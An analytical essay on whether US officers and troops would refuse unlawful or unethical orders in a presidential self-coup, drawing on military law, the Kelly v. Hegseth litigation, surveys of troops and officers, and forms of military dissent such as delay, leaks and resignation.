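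A general, by contrast, has lawyers. If they convince him that the seizure is a crime, he knows the order is unlawful and loses the defense that he was following orders. Legal advice therefore makes refusal more likely at the top of the chain of command, where a refusal stops the most troops. It also gives a president who wants obedience a reason to prefer compliant lawyers, which is partly why the dismissal of senior military lawyers in 2025 matters.

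### When the illegality is in Washington

Much of what troops would do in a self-coup, such as standing at doors, stopping cars and moving boxes, would look ordinary to them. These acts are illegal because the president lacks the authority to order them, but his authority may depend on facts that soldiers cannot check, such as whether a rebellion exists or an intelligence report is genuine. The manifest-illegality test is therefore weakest against the orders that most endanger a democracy.

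Government lawyers can make refusal even less likely. Ghiotto (2025), who teaches law at the University of Illinois, argues that a legal opinion from the executive branch gives a president's order a "gloss of lawfulness" before officers receive it. To reject that opinion, officers must apply a vague and technical test with only their own understanding of the law or the advice of military lawyers, who are poorly placed to settle such questions. Because officers can lose their careers or their liberty if they are wrong, they have good reason to obey.

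A soldier who refuses an order may never get a ruling on whether it was lawful, as the case of Michael New suggests. New, an Army medic, refused in 1995 to wear United Nations insignia for a peacekeeping mission in Macedonia. He argued, among other things, that the president had no authority to send him there. The military judge treated the legality of the deployment as a political question that a court-martial should not decide, so the order was still presumed lawful. The court-martial convicted New, and the highest military court upheld the conviction in 2001. *What to Know About Obeying an Unlawful Military Order*, a guide by the law firm UCMJ Defense, lists the case as an example of the presumption. New's legal argument was not strong, and an order to change a uniform is very different from an order to seize ballots. But a court-martial might also decline to rule on the argument of a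 soldier who refused to guard a building because he thought the president had invented an emergency.

Officers would have a stronger case for refusing an order if a court had ruled against the president, so he would want troops to act before a judge could rule.

### Lawful but unethical orders

American military doctrine calls for soldiers to refuse some orders that military law requires them to obey. Army leadership doctrine, quoted in the post about Maurer, instructs soldiers to "reject and report illegal, unethical, or immoral orders." But an officer who rejects an order as unethical commits a crime under Article 90 or 92 if the order is lawful.

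Joshua Braver, a law professor at the University of Wisconsin, tried to resolve this conflict in an April 2026 law review article. He had spent six months observing a military college and had interviewed writers of Army doctrine. On the podcast Wisconsin Law in Action (2026), he explains that by "unethical" he means contrary to the professional ethics of officers, which differ from personal morality. Doctors and lawyers also face conflicts between law and professional ethics, but their professions settle them differently. The American Medical Association tells doctors that their ethical responsibilities should prevail over the law, while the bar expects lawyers to follow the law even when it hurts a client. Braver finds no equally settled answer for officers. They have strong reasons to obey, because an order can be a matter of life and death and because the chain of command leads to an elected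 president. But they also believe that the public will stop trusting an army that becomes partisan.

Braver proposes that officers should disobey a lawful order only if it is patently unethical, meaning that the profession as a whole, and not just the officer, would regard it as a flagrant violation. One of his examples is attending a political rally in uniform. The officer must tell his commander openly that he is refusing and why, and must accept the possibility of a court-martial. Braver compares this to the civil disobedience of Martin Luther King, who thought that people who broke unjust laws should accept the penalty. The court-martial would be made up of fellow officers trained in the same ethics, and Braver hopes they would acquit someone who had really followed the professional consensus, even if he had broken the law.

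Braver's proposal is much narrower than letting officers follow their consciences. Andrew Milburn, a former Marine colonel, argues in War on the Rocks' *When Not to Obey Orders* that an officer's oath and his responsibility for his troops oblige him to exercise some moral autonomy, and more as he rises in rank. When he first made the argument, critics including Kohn treated it as an attack on civilian control. Braver avoids some of that criticism by requiring a consensus, so one general's strong feelings would not be enough. He also requires openness, which rules out the quiet stalling that civilians find hardest to detect.

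Critics can still object that Braver puts officers' judgment above that of elected leaders. Outside the Beltway's *Lawful But Unethical Orders* asks whether officers should substitute their judgment for the commander-in-chief's, and even a professional consensus is the judgment of unelected people. If most officers thought withdrawing from a war violated their ethics, their agreement would make refusal more dangerous, because a united officer corps is harder for civilians to overrule. Braver would presumably answer that such a withdrawal is a policy choice and does not flagrantly violate the code, but officers would still decide where that line falls. Another essay in War on the Rocks distinguishes orders that would harm the mission, are immoral, or seem to undermine the political order, and argues that an officer's judgment has a different value for each. Schake's doubts about officers'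 competence apply most strongly to the last kind.

Braver's proposal also has practical problems. Because the judge rules on whether the order was lawful and conscience is no excuse, the panel could acquit the officer only by disregarding the law. Commanders choose the panel's members, so a president who had filled the senior ranks with loyalists could expect less sympathetic panels and, over time, a different consensus. Consensus can also form too late. Braver cites General Mark Milley's walk with President Trump to a photo opportunity during the 2020 protests as an obvious violation, but the condemnation and Milley's apology came afterward. His rule is therefore most useful for blatant partisan orders, such as an order to appear at a campaign event, and much less useful for disputed deployments, which are likely to divide officers as much as lawyers.

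### The "illegal orders" video

In November 2025 six Democratic members of Congress, all veterans or former intelligence officers, released a video reminding troops and intelligence staff that they could refuse illegal orders. Senator Mark Kelly, a retired Navy captain, appeared with Senator Elissa Slotkin and Representatives Jason Crow, Chris Deluzio, Maggie Goodlander and Chrissy Houlahan, who later supported him in court with the *Brief for Amici Curiae* by Goodlander, Crow and colleagues (2026). "Our laws are clear. You can refuse illegal orders," Kelly said, according to Bloomberg Government's *Judge Leans to Mark Kelly Free-Speech Claim in Hegseth Fight*. His summary of the law is correct, but it omits that a soldier can refuse an illegal order safely only if a judge later agrees that it was illegal.

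Trump called the lawmakers traitors and said they should be arrested and tried. In January 2026 his defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, censured Kelly, the only one of the six with a military pension. The Free Speech Center's *Mark Kelly v. Pete Hegseth* (2026) describes the censure letter, in which Hegseth called for the Navy to consider reducing Kelly's retired rank and pay and threatened him with criminal prosecution if he continued. Hegseth objected to the video and to Kelly's criticism of National Guard deployments, strikes on suspected drug boats, and the firing of admirals and generals. Kelly sued on January 12, arguing that the First Amendment and the constitutional protection for legislators' speech covered his statements. Prosecutors also tried and failed to get a grand jury to indict him, News From The States (2026) reported.

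On February 12 Judge Richard Leon, a George W. Bush appointee, issued a preliminary injunction that stopped the Pentagon from punishing Kelly while the case continued. Courts have long allowed tighter limits on the speech of serving troops than on civilians' speech. Leon found that no court had extended those limits to retirees, let alone to a retired officer overseeing the military as a senator. Democracy Docket's *‘Horsefeathers!’* reports that he declined to extend them.

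The government appealed on February 24, and three judges of the federal appeals court in Washington heard the case on May 7. The government's lawyers argued that military retirees, like serving troops, have weaker free-speech rights than private citizens. Under questioning, one of the lawyers conceded that Kelly had never told anyone to disobey lawful orders, according to Law&Crime's *'I mean, this is really basic'* (2026). Two judges seemed to favor Kelly, and one of them, Florence Pan, indicated that the court might uphold the injunction without deciding how far retired officers' free-speech rights extend. The court had not ruled by mid-June 2026, when the latest entry in Law360's *Mark Kelly v. Pete Hegseth, et al* (2026) was the May hearing.

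Leon's ruling protects a retired officer who sits in the Senate. The Washington Times (2026) reported that Leon conceded Hegseth might have had an argument for punishing someone on active duty, so a serving colonel who repeated Kelly's words to her battalion could not count on the same protection.

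## What officers and troops say they would do

Most American troops know that they should refuse some orders. Far fewer say they would refuse a specific order, and many senior officers think they are also allowed to disobey lawful orders. Researchers have learned this from anonymous surveys and from experiments in which they vary a question or message and compare the answers.

### Orders to kill civilians

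The University of Massachusetts Amherst's Human Security Lab polled 818 active-duty troops between June 13 and June 30, 2025. Charli Carpenter, the lab's director, and Geraldine Santoso, a doctoral student, described the results in an article that Asia Times republished. Only 9% of the troops said they would "obey any order," another 9% did not know, and 2% had no comment. According to UMass Amherst (2025), the remaining 80% understand their duty to uphold the Constitution, human rights and humanitarian law even under orders to violate them.

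In their written answers, about a quarter of the troops described orders that were obviously wrong, criminal or unconstitutional, which is close to the legal test for refusing an order. Another 8% mentioned immoral orders, which American law does not always let them refuse. Just over 40% gave examples, most often orders to harm civilians. More troops cited international law than US law as their standard, and some expected the government to legalize what is now illegal. "The new laws will allow it," one wrote. A legal opinion from the president's lawyers may do less to reassure a soldier who thinks this way.

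The troops were less willing to disobey when Carpenter and Santoso asked about specific orders. Between a third and a half said they would refuse to torture prisoners, shoot civilians, let civilians starve, or take part in a nuclear attack on a city. Of those who got the nuclear question first, 69% said they would obey, compared with 56% of those who had already answered questions about manifestly unlawful orders. In another part of the survey, reminding troops that shooting civilians violates international law raised willingness to disobey by 8 percentage points.

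The 13-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance if about half the troops got each version of the nuclear question. Thinking about the law may have changed their minds, but troops who had just explained when soldiers must disobey may also have wanted to appear consistent, or guessed which answer the researchers hoped for. Even in the version that drew more refusals, most said they would bomb the city.

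The same lab and the polling firm YouGov surveyed 750 veterans and active-duty personnel that month and got a different result. UMass Amherst's *As Iran Crisis Unfolded, Military-Trained Americans' Support of President's Sole Authority* reports that 44% would take part in the nuclear bombing of a city, 42% would refuse, and 14% chose "other." Some in the last group said it would depend on whether an enemy had used a nuclear weapon first. The people in this poll were probably much older. In a similar survey by the lab and YouGov a year earlier, 47% of the military respondents were 65 or over, according to Human Security Lab's *Military v. Civilian Attitudes Toward Nuclear Use and Legality* (2024). Estimates from a single month were 44%, 56% and 69%, so none of them is a reliable forecast of how many troops would obey.

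These polls mostly concern atrocities. A soldier who would refuse to shoot civilians might still stand guard outside a parliament that the president had closed.

### Orders from a president who attacks democracy

In *Military Personnel, Order Following, and Anti-Democratic Leadership*, an experiment published in March 2026, Haverford College political scientist Zach Oberfield asked US servicemembers how they would respond to a president who acted against democracy. He also tested whether messages defending democracy, one from a bipartisan Congress and one from military leaders, would influence them.

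Some of the servicemembers remained committed to following orders, while others were open to disobeying the president. A message from Congress made them more willing to disobey unlawful orders, but a message from military leaders had no effect.

Oberfield's result supports the idea that soldiers find it easier to refuse a president when another elected body backs them. They may see a general's warning as one more opinion from inside the military, but a message from both parties in Congress as a sign that the objection to an order is not just partisan. But a president attempting a self-coup usually has supporters in the legislature, so a bipartisan message may be hardest to get when soldiers most need it. The six lawmakers in the "illegal orders" video were all Democrats, and Oberfield's result does not show whether a message from one party would work.

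The generals' message failed, which is surprising in such a hierarchical institution. Generals still matter because they can stop an order without persuading anyone below them.

### Cadets who would follow orders

Officers begin learning the military's norms as students. In *Following Orders or Following the Oath?*, Brooks, Robinson and Urben (2024) analyze a survey of 1,470 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, to learn how strongly future officers were committed to the Constitution and to staying out of party politics. The survey dates from December 2019 and January 2020.

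Cadets might be reluctant to admit that they would carry out an undemocratic order, so the survey included a list experiment. In a typical list experiment, researchers randomly divide people into two groups. One group might read four harmless statements, while the other reads the same four and a sensitive fifth. Each person reports only how many statements he agrees with, so nobody reveals which ones unless he agrees with all of them or none. The two groups should agree with the harmless statements equally often, so the difference between their averages is the share who agree with the sensitive one. If the averages are 2.0 and 2.3, that share is about 30%.

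With this protection, many cadets supported following civilian orders even when these conflicted with democratic traditions. *Huntington, Janowitz, or None of the Above?* (2020), an early version of the study, called this evidence "concerning." Military Times' *First survey of West Point cadets' attitudes about civil-military relations raises concerns* (2020), citing a working paper, reported that 28% of the cadets would not "resist civilian orders that threaten the country's democratic traditions."

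Eugene Fidell, a military lawyer who had co-founded a legal advice network for troops, told Military Times that this question was vague. Resisting might mean objecting in private or refusing outright, and an order can be lawful and still threaten a tradition. Schake, who defends strict obedience, would want officers to carry out such an order. So some of the 28% may have been giving the standard answer about civilian control, and would still refuse to help close Congress.

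Brooks and colleagues also found that cadets support a norm as long as it does not conflict with their party loyalties, a pattern the researchers call "selective endorsement." For example, a Republican cadet might object when a general criticizes a Republican president but not when he criticizes a Democratic one. *What Makes a Military Professional?* (Brooks, Robinson and Urben 2022), an earlier article on the same survey, sorted the cadets into five groups by their pattern of belief. About a quarter had "motivated" norms, which they followed when convenient and dropped when the rules clashed with their partisan identity.

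Selective endorsement would weaken the oath most when a president's own party is well represented in the ranks. In the survey, taken under a Republican president, 57% of the cadets called themselves Republicans and 24% Democrats. But the evidence that party affected their willingness to follow undemocratic orders is weaker, and Brooks and colleagues write only that party "may play a role." List experiments are imprecise for small groups. Under ordinary assumptions, an estimate for all 1,470 cadets would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, and one for the Democrats alone about 20.

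### Officers asked about protesters

Party loyalty seemed to matter less among mid-career officers. For *Polarization versus professionalism*, Hanson and Knuppe (2024) surveyed 137 officers at the Naval War College in 2022, along with 800 American voters. Everyone read about two imaginary crises. In one, a crowd surrounded the Wisconsin State Capitol to stop officials from certifying the decisive votes in a presidential election. In the other, a protest over a statue turned into a week of riots after a police officer shot someone. Hanson and Knuppe randomly varied which party the protesters supported.

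Over both crises, 23% of the officers supported sending Army troops to stop the protesters, compared with 67% of the voters. The officers thought soldiers were the wrong people for the job, but they were not lenient toward protesters, since 64% of them wanted to give the police military-style weapons. Officers with more than twenty years of service were the most opposed to sending troops, perhaps because they had absorbed the military's norms over their careers, or because the services had promoted officers who already held them.

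Hanson and Knuppe found that the protesters' party made no significant difference to the officers' answers. This is reassuring, but with only 137 officers, they could easily have missed a partisan gap of ten points. Only about a fifth of the students they approached took part.

Some officers also told the researchers that the Posse Comitatus Act made any such deployment illegal, although both scenarios fell within its exceptions. A president's lawyers could correct that mistake in a real crisis. Hanson and Knuppe think professional commitment explains more of the opposition, partly because veterans, who had received similar early training, were about as supportive of sending troops as other civilians.

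The officers' reluctance would not always protect democracy. In the Wisconsin scenario, the troops would have had the governor's permission to defend officials certifying an election. Officers who dislike all domestic missions may be as hesitant to help stop a mob as to help a president suppress protesters.

Hanson and Knuppe asked officers whether they supported a deployment, not whether they would refuse to join it. An officer could oppose the mission, tell his commander so, and still take part.

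### Colonels who would disobey lawful orders

Just Security's *What Do Future U.S. Generals Think About Dissent, Disobedience, and Resignation?* reports an anonymous survey of 221 officers at three American war colleges, which train many future generals. The survey ran from August 2020 to May 2021. Most of the officers were lieutenant colonels, colonels or their naval equivalents, with about twenty years of service, and roughly 74% were in the Army.

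Just over 87% agreed that top officers can sometimes disobey a lawful but immoral or unwise civilian order and still be loyal to a higher good. This goes well beyond the right to refuse illegal orders and contradicts the view that civilians have a right to be wrong. About 60% agreed that, for someone prepared to resign or disobey over a disastrous decision, changing the decision matters more than any harm to civil-military relations.

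The question behind the 87% seems to have encouraged agreement. It opened with General Milley's remark that subordinates are "empowered to disobey a specific order" for a higher purpose, then asked whether a similar argument applied to senior advisers facing immoral orders. Agreeing that an officer can disobey and remain loyal is different from planning to disobey. When the survey asked officers how they themselves would respond to an immoral order, only about 15% were inclined to disobey. About 35% would "slow-roll" it, carrying it out as slowly as possible, and about 66% would go around the chain of command.

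The survey also described orders that officers were to assume were lawful, and asked whether they would resign in protest:

| Order or decision | Likely or very likely to resign |
|---|---|
| Use the military to support one faction during civil unrest | 55% |
| Kill the families of suspected terrorists | 52% |
| Intern citizens who came from "high-threat countries" | 43% |
| Use interrogation methods that resemble torture | 39% |
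| Start an unnecessary war with unachievable aims | 36% |

The officers reacted most strongly to the order closest to a self-coup, which is encouraging, but more than a third would also consider resigning over a war that elected leaders had the right to start. *The Military Officer's Oath to Disobey Lawful but Unethical Orders* (Braver, 2026) relies on a professional consensus about unethical orders. The survey does not measure that consensus directly, because resigning is a bigger step than condemning an order. Still, officers who disagree this much about resigning might also disagree about which orders are plainly unethical.

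Older polls suggest that support for resignation was growing. *Frameworks for Dissent and Principled Resignation in the US Military* (Georgetown Journal of International Affairs, 2020) reports that 26% of veterans in 1999 and 63% in 2014 thought a senior officer should resign in protest over an immoral order. The war college questionnaire referred officers to this article, which presents the cases for and against disobedience, and reading it may have influenced some of their answers.

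### Too willing to disobey, or too willing to obey?

The war college survey worries people who want officers to respect civilian decisions, and the cadet survey worries people who expect the oath to stop a self-coup. Both fears could be justified, because officers who feel free to judge lawful orders, and whose judgment follows their party, might obstruct a president they dislike and help one they like overturn an election. The surveys do not show how common such officers are, because the cadets and the colonels answered different questions and the war colleges allowed their survey only on condition that it not analyze answers by party.

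Officers may also resist civilians for reasons unrelated to democracy. *Twice the Citizen* (Brooks and Grewal 2022) used surveys of 2,901 officers and cadets in 1998 and 1999, 275 veterans in 2014, and 770 West Point cadets in 2020. In all three, people who considered military culture superior to civilian culture tended to have less confidence in civilian leaders and weaker support for civilian control. They were more likely to favor appealing to the public against civilian decisions, insisting that civilians follow military advice, or reserving some areas of policy for the military. These are correlations, but they suggest that willingness to disobey is a poor measure of commitment to the Constitution, since an officer who would refuse to close Congress might also refuse to accept a budget it had passed.

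### From answers to conduct

Carpenter cautions that her own poll doesn't settle whether troops would actually disobey, which she calls "a murkier question" in a column quoted in UMass Amherst's *Carpenter Pens Column on Unlawful Orders*. Soldiers can say in a survey that they would refuse an order without risking the court-martial they could face for actually refusing one. The war college survey also told officers to assume that they were very confident in their own assessments, which set aside doubt about the facts, one of the main reasons to obey in a real crisis.

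Someone giving orders can also take over responsibility for the result. Lawfare's *The Psychology of a New Obedience Paradigm* describes experiments from the 1960s in which the psychologist Stanley Milgram told volunteers to give another person what they believed were increasingly strong electric shocks. Milgram thought many obeyed because they transferred responsibility to the experimenter. A soldier filling in a questionnaire has no commander beside him to take on that responsibility.

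A soldier answering a survey also does not have his unit beside him. Joyce (2021) argues in *Mixed Messages* that respect for human rights and obedience to civilians usually support each other in strong democracies but can conflict in weak ones, and that soldiers may then fall back on loyalty to one another. She tested this in Liberia, where the United States had rebuilt the army after a civil war, using a scenario in which civilians ordered soldiers to repress protests. Joyce (2022) reports in *Soldiers' Dilemma* that the soldiers prioritized their unit, the military and their shared goals, and that those with more American training did so most strongly. Her explanation is that training in teamwork also builds cohesion.

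Liberia's army is very different from America's, but loyalty to comrades matters in both. That loyalty could spread disobedience as well as prevent it. Carpenter and Santoso cite the criminologist Eva Whitehead, who studied real refusals of illegal orders and found that when some troops disobey, even indirectly, others find it easier to do the same. Surveys of individual soldiers will miss this effect and could overstate or understate how many would disobey.

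Researchers have occasionally surveyed soldiers while their army was deciding whether to use force against protesters. Grewal (2024), in *Military Repression and Restraint in Algeria*, surveyed 2,235 people who said they were military personnel during the mass protests of 2019 and 2020, which the army did not put down by force. He attributes this restraint to the protesters' nonviolence and friendliness toward soldiers, and to a belief within the military that its harsher methods in the 1990s had been a mistake. Soldiers' decisions thus depended partly on how protesters behaved, which most hypothetical survey questions leave out.

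Grewal recruited his respondents through Facebook advertisements (*Supplementary Materials for "Military Repression and Restraint in Algeria"*, 2023). Online recruitment can reach soldiers whom an army might not let researchers interview, but impostors can also take part. For *Fraud in Online Surveys* (2022), Bell and Gift paid a well-known American research firm to survey current and former members of the US Army. They asked a basic question about saluting and checked the respondents' accounts of their careers. 43.3% got the saluting question wrong, and another 35.5% described careers that federal law or Army rules made impossible. A further 3% described highly improbable careers, which brought the invalid share of the sample to 81.8%.

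Bell and Gift did not name the firm, and they note that firms differ greatly in quality control, so their result does not discredit every online poll of soldiers. But a sample as bad as theirs would mostly measure how civilians imagine soldiers should answer. NORC's *Fraudulent respondents and bots in nonprobability surveys* (2026), a research review, concludes that verifying the identity of online respondents has become increasingly difficult.

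Researchers who work through West Point or a war college can be much surer that their respondents are soldiers, but they need the institution's permission. One war college dean told the researcher behind the 2020–21 survey that the college feared "politically motivated reprisals" if the study named it.

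## Ways officers resist without refusing an order

Officers who object to a decision rarely refuse an order openly, and they often do not need to, because they can act before the leader gives one. *Slow Rolls, Shoulder-Taps, and Coups* (Brooks and Pion-Berlin, 2022) cites the United States in 2020, Chile in 2019 and Tunisia in 2011, where military leaders resisted using force against protesters. Apparently, no president in these cases gave an explicit order to use force that the army then defied, so a count of refused orders would omit all three.

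Brooks and Pion-Berlin sort the tactics of dissent into four groups by how each tactic pressures a leader. A determined leader has ways to defeat each kind.

| Tactics | Who acts | Whom they try to move | How they work | How a leader can defeat them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Domestic-political** | Senior and retired officers | Voters, legislators, party leaders | Statements, leaks and lobbying raise the political cost of a decision | Punish or discredit the speakers |
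| **Bureaucratic** | Commanders, planners, lawyers | The leader and his advisers | Officers delay a decision, reshape it or withhold information | Set deadlines, seek other advice, bypass the usual offices |
| **Coercive** | Commanders with troops | The leader | They use force against him or withhold force he needs | Use police or more willing units |
| **Organizational** | Senior commanders | Other soldiers | Speeches, memos and promotions unite the ranks against a decision | Take control of promotions |

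### Advice and legal review

The least controversial way to resist is to argue in private before the leader decides. Feaver and Kohn, in the National Defense University reader, call this "speaking up, not speaking out." It works only if the leader listens. They write that during Trump's first term, officials repeatedly developed a policy through the regular process, only for the president to undo it with a tweet.

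Officers can ask for a doubtful order in writing, or for a detailed justification, which takes time and creates a record that could later incriminate whoever gave the order. They can also cite existing rules to avoid a task. When Indira Gandhi imposed emergency rule on India in the 1970s, the army avoided helping her suppress the opposition by citing rules that limited its role to fighting external enemies, according to Brooks and Pion-Berlin.

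A president can defeat legal review by choosing who makes the final decision. In February 2025 Trump issued an executive order making his and the attorney general's legal opinions binding on the whole executive branch, including troops. Bertrand and Cohen report in *Top lawyer for military joint chiefs told chairman that officers should retire* that the lawyer, Brigadier General Eric Widmar, advised that only the Justice Department could decide whether the president's orders were legal. Under that advice, a commander's request for legal review would end with the president's own appointees. Maurer (2025), in *JAGs Alone Can't Defend Rule of Law*, argues that institutional obstacles also prevent military lawyers in tactical units from stopping misuse of the army.

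### Delay and concealment

Officers can also shape a decision by limiting the choices they present. In 2009 Barack Obama wanted a fully developed plan for fighting terrorists in Afghanistan without a larger counterinsurgency campaign. His senior commanders resisted providing one and promoted the larger campaign. Feaver and Kohn object because a president has the right to choose, even wrongly, and needs to see the alternatives to do so. Officers often disagree with one another, so a president can respond by consulting others. In 2006 George W. Bush had distinguished military advisers on both sides of the debate over sending more troops to Iraq.

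Officers can still alter how a decision takes effect after a leader has made it. In the 2000s, Senegal's president, Abdoulaye Wade, gave the army a list of officers he wanted to make generals. The army removed several names. When Wade got some of his favorites promoted, the army gave them noncombat jobs and set them up for early compulsory retirement. This was resistance to politicization, as Brooks and Pion-Berlin describe it, but it also let the army decide which of an elected president's choices to honor.

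In 2020, the American diplomat James Jeffrey, who was retiring as envoy for Syria, said "We were always playing shell games" to keep leaders from knowing how many US troops were there, according to Defense One's *Outgoing Syria Envoy Admits Hiding US Troop Numbers; Praises Trump's Mideast Record* (2020). Trump had ordered the troops out in December 2018 and again in October 2019, and each time officials persuaded him to leave some behind. In 2019, he initially agreed to leave about two hundred. Jeffrey said the real number was "a lot more than" that, and anonymous officials put it at about 900. Just Security found that the Pentagon was withholding troop numbers that Congress had required it to publish, so the public could not check either figure.

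Jeffrey's team was protecting a policy preference rather than the constitution. A president may lawfully bring troops home, and Jeffrey wanted to keep them in Syria for strategic reasons, to deny territory to Russia and the Syrian government and to stop the Islamic State from recovering. He also said that officials had twice changed Trump's mind by finding "five better arguments" for staying, which was advice Trump was free to reject. Hiding the numbers, by contrast, prevented Trump from knowing whether anyone had carried out his decision and voters from judging him on it.

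Delay is easier to justify in a self-coup, when a few hours can matter. But officers who stall secretly never have to explain whether they are protecting the legislature or a policy they like. Braver's requirement that officers refuse openly is better in this respect, though a general who announces his refusal gives the president more time to replace him.

### Going public

Leaks and public statements work by turning voters or legislators against a decision. In Colombia, soldiers helped journalists reveal a plan to pay bonuses based on the number of enemy fighters killed. Under an earlier scheme, troops had murdered civilians and dressed the bodies as rebels. The government admitted that the new plan existed and abandoned it. Officers could also leak information to protect a weapons program, so the value of a leak depends on what it reveals.

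A commander can also contradict a president without criticizing him. During mass protests in 2019, Chile's president, Sebastián Piñera, declared that the country was "at war with a powerful enemy." The next day General Javier Iturriaga said, "the truth is, I am not at war with anyone." Brooks and Pion-Berlin report that his statement calmed the public and led the defense minister to tell troops not to fire on protesters. They think the army gained no political power from it. Other statements are closer to threats. In 2018, for example, a Brazilian army commander's message pressed the supreme court to keep a former president in prison.

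Retired officers can voice public criticism that serving officers cannot, without risk of being fired. In 2006, half a dozen retired American generals called for Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld to resign over the Iraq war. Such statements are influential partly because listeners assume that serving officers agree, which is hard to verify. An administration that wants to silence retired officers can threaten their rank and pensions, as Hegseth tried to do with Senator Kelly.

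### Withholding force and uniting the ranks

Troops can deploy as ordered and then do less than the leader wanted. When Ecuador's president sent soldiers to restore order during protests in 2019, they guarded roads and commercial areas and left most of the repression to the police. This kept the army from attacking protesters but did not protect them from the police.

The same tactic can endanger a democracy. In 1987 Argentina's elected government ordered troops to crush a mutiny at an army base, and the troops slowed their approach in protest. Brooks and Pion-Berlin treat both cases as forms of "conditional compliance."

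Commanders can also influence opinion within the army. In January 2011, during an uprising against Tunisia's ruler, Zine El Abidine Ben Ali, the government spread false reports that the army had left the capital. The army chief, Rachid Ammar, ordered his troops to make their presence known, which signaled to lower ranks that their leaders opposed using the army for repression. But commanders can also rally soldiers around their own interests. Indian generals led a successful campaign against a 2004 proposal to repeal a law that shields soldiers from prosecution in troubled regions.

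### Resigning in protest

*Exit as Voice* (The Strategy Bridge, 2020) reports that no serving American general or admiral had resigned on principle in the previous twenty years. Some had retired early, but this differs from resigning because a superior can reject a request to retire. The best-known supposed resignation is that of Air Force chief of staff Ronald Fogleman in 1997. Feaver and Kohn say he asked to retire because he believed civilian leaders had lost confidence in his judgment. He left silently so that his retirement would not look like a protest, but many people saw it as one.

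Defenders of resignation argue that it leaves civilian control intact. The president can still carry out the policy with another officer, while the public learns that a senior expert thought it seriously wrong. *Exit as Voice* supports rare, public resignations as a way to influence future decisions. James Dubik, a retired general, would allow officers to resign on moral grounds only if they did so privately and did not threaten to embarrass the president.

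Jim Golby, then a serving Army major, doubted in *Beyond the Resignation Debate* (2015) that officers could keep their reasons for resigning private. He argued that staff would leak the reasons and that the president's opponents in Congress would demand them. He also criticized Dubik's test of an immoral policy, whether it "wastes lives," because a general could apply it to any president who gave him fewer troops than he wanted. Still, about 53% of officers in the war college survey preferred to resign quietly, and about 18% supported publishing a letter of explanation first, according to Just Security.

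Feaver and Kohn object that a norm of resignation would turn advice into a threat. A top commander's resignation would cause a political crisis, so a president would treat every objection as a possible threat to resign. He might give in, or he might choose more pliable generals and consult them only for show. This fear has some support from Britain in 1914, when a cavalry commander and seventy-five officers threatened to resign rather than help impose self-government for Ireland, and the elected government retreated. Officers might also resign when there is no emergency. Golby reports that veterans' support for resignation grew even for orders that were merely "unwise", from 27% in 1999 to 59% in 2014.

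Resignation would also probably fail to change the policy the officer opposes, according to *On Resignation*, an article in Armed Forces & Society. Leaving gives the president a chance to appoint someone more willing, and in 2025 Hegseth invited generals who disagreed with him to "do the honorable thing and resign." Admiral Alvin Holsey, who had reportedly expressed concerns about strikes on suspected drug boats, retired early that year as head of Southern Command. The command was still overseeing the strikes in July 2026, according to Rutledge. Replacements are not always more willing, though. When Brett McGurk resigned as envoy to the coalition against the Islamic State over Trump's 2018 order to leave Syria, he was succeeded by Jeffrey, whose team later hid the troop numbers.

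These arguments mostly concern lawful policies. If an order is illegal, an officer can refuse it and stay in the military. According to Bertrand and Cohen, Widmar nevertheless advised the chairman of the Joint Chiefs in November 2025 that officers who received an unlawful order should consider retiring. Their sources said he did not mention the duty to disobey. Maurer told them that the advice was legally mistaken, and that retirement could also keep an officer quiet because retirees remain subject to military justice. A general who retires instead of refusing to help close the legislature also spares the president from having to fire him, which would take time and might expose the order.

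### Israel's reservists in 2023

In 2023 thousands of Israeli reservists threatened to withdraw their service together over a plan by Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu's coalition to limit the courts' power to strike down government decisions. Supporters said the plan would restore the balance between branches of government, and critics said it would remove a vital check. The coalition was acting through legislation, so soldiers had no order to refuse.

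Israeli reservists could weaken the air force without disobeying an order if they stopped volunteering. According to DW, most Israelis who serve do so for two or three years as conscripts, and some continue in the reserves into their forties and later as volunteers. In Cyprus Mail's *Israeli air force reservists threaten to stop volunteering over judicial overhaul* (2023), air force veterans said that volunteers made up about half the crews on combat missions.

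The protest began in March, when 37 pilots and navigators from an F-15 squadron said they would skip a training day, according to Reuters' *Dozens of Israeli reserve pilots ditch drill to protest judicial overhaul*. By early July, 110 air force reservists had written to the defense minister, and on July 11 hundreds of cyberwarfare specialists said they would stop reporting for duty. Ten days later, 1,142 air force reservists signed a letter threatening to stop volunteering. The signatories included 235 fighter pilots and addressed parliament as well as their commanders, according to Friling's *Israel's Netanyahu faces crisis as some military reservists suspend service* (2023). The next day Brothers in Arms, a group of 10,000 reservists, announced that its members would no longer volunteer. In The Irish Times' *We serve the kingdom, not the king* (2023), one reservist said he had fought in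 every war for 25 years and found the decision very hard.

The military said it was examining the letter's impact, and the chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, urged reservists to keep serving. National Security Minister Itamar Ben-Gvir called refusing service dangerous for the country, according to Israel Hayom's *IDF assessing situation after over 1,000 air force reservists issue rare protest* (2023). Another critic, quoted by Common Dreams, warned that it would be "the end of democracy" if military figures succeeded in dictating policy by threats.

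The reservists had a better case than officers who stall in secret. They acted openly, withdrew from voluntary service, and did not threaten anyone with force. But a pilots' strike could leave the country unable to defend itself, unlike the strikes that businesses and unions were threatening at the same time. Critics were right to worry about soldiers using that power to bargain over constitutional law. Reservists on the right could make the same threat against a government that proposed to give up settlements in the West Bank.

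Parliament passed the first part of the overhaul on July 24 despite the threats. After Hamas attacked Israel in October, Brothers in Arms called on reservists to report for duty. The Supreme Court struck down the law in January 2024.

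## US military leaders in the 2020 protests and the election transition

American officers and defense officials used several of these methods between June 2020 and January 2021, when President Donald Trump wanted troops to put down protests and then tried to stay in office after losing the election. None of them openly refused an order from him. The best evidence of what they did is their testimony to Congress, where lying is a crime. Some of the most famous quotations come only from memoirs or from books that rely heavily on unnamed sources.

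### The argument over troops in June 2020

A Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd, a Black man, on May 25, 2020, and protests spread across the country, some of them violent. On the morning of June 1, Trump told his advisers that he wanted up to 10,000 active-duty troops in Washington. Mark Esper, then secretary of defense, described the meeting in the House January 6 Select Committee's *Interview of Mark Esper* (2022). Esper told Trump that police should handle the protests, with National Guard support if necessary. Attorney General William Barr and General Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, agreed. All three thought conditions did not justify invoking the Insurrection Act, which Trump would have needed to send in active-duty troops.

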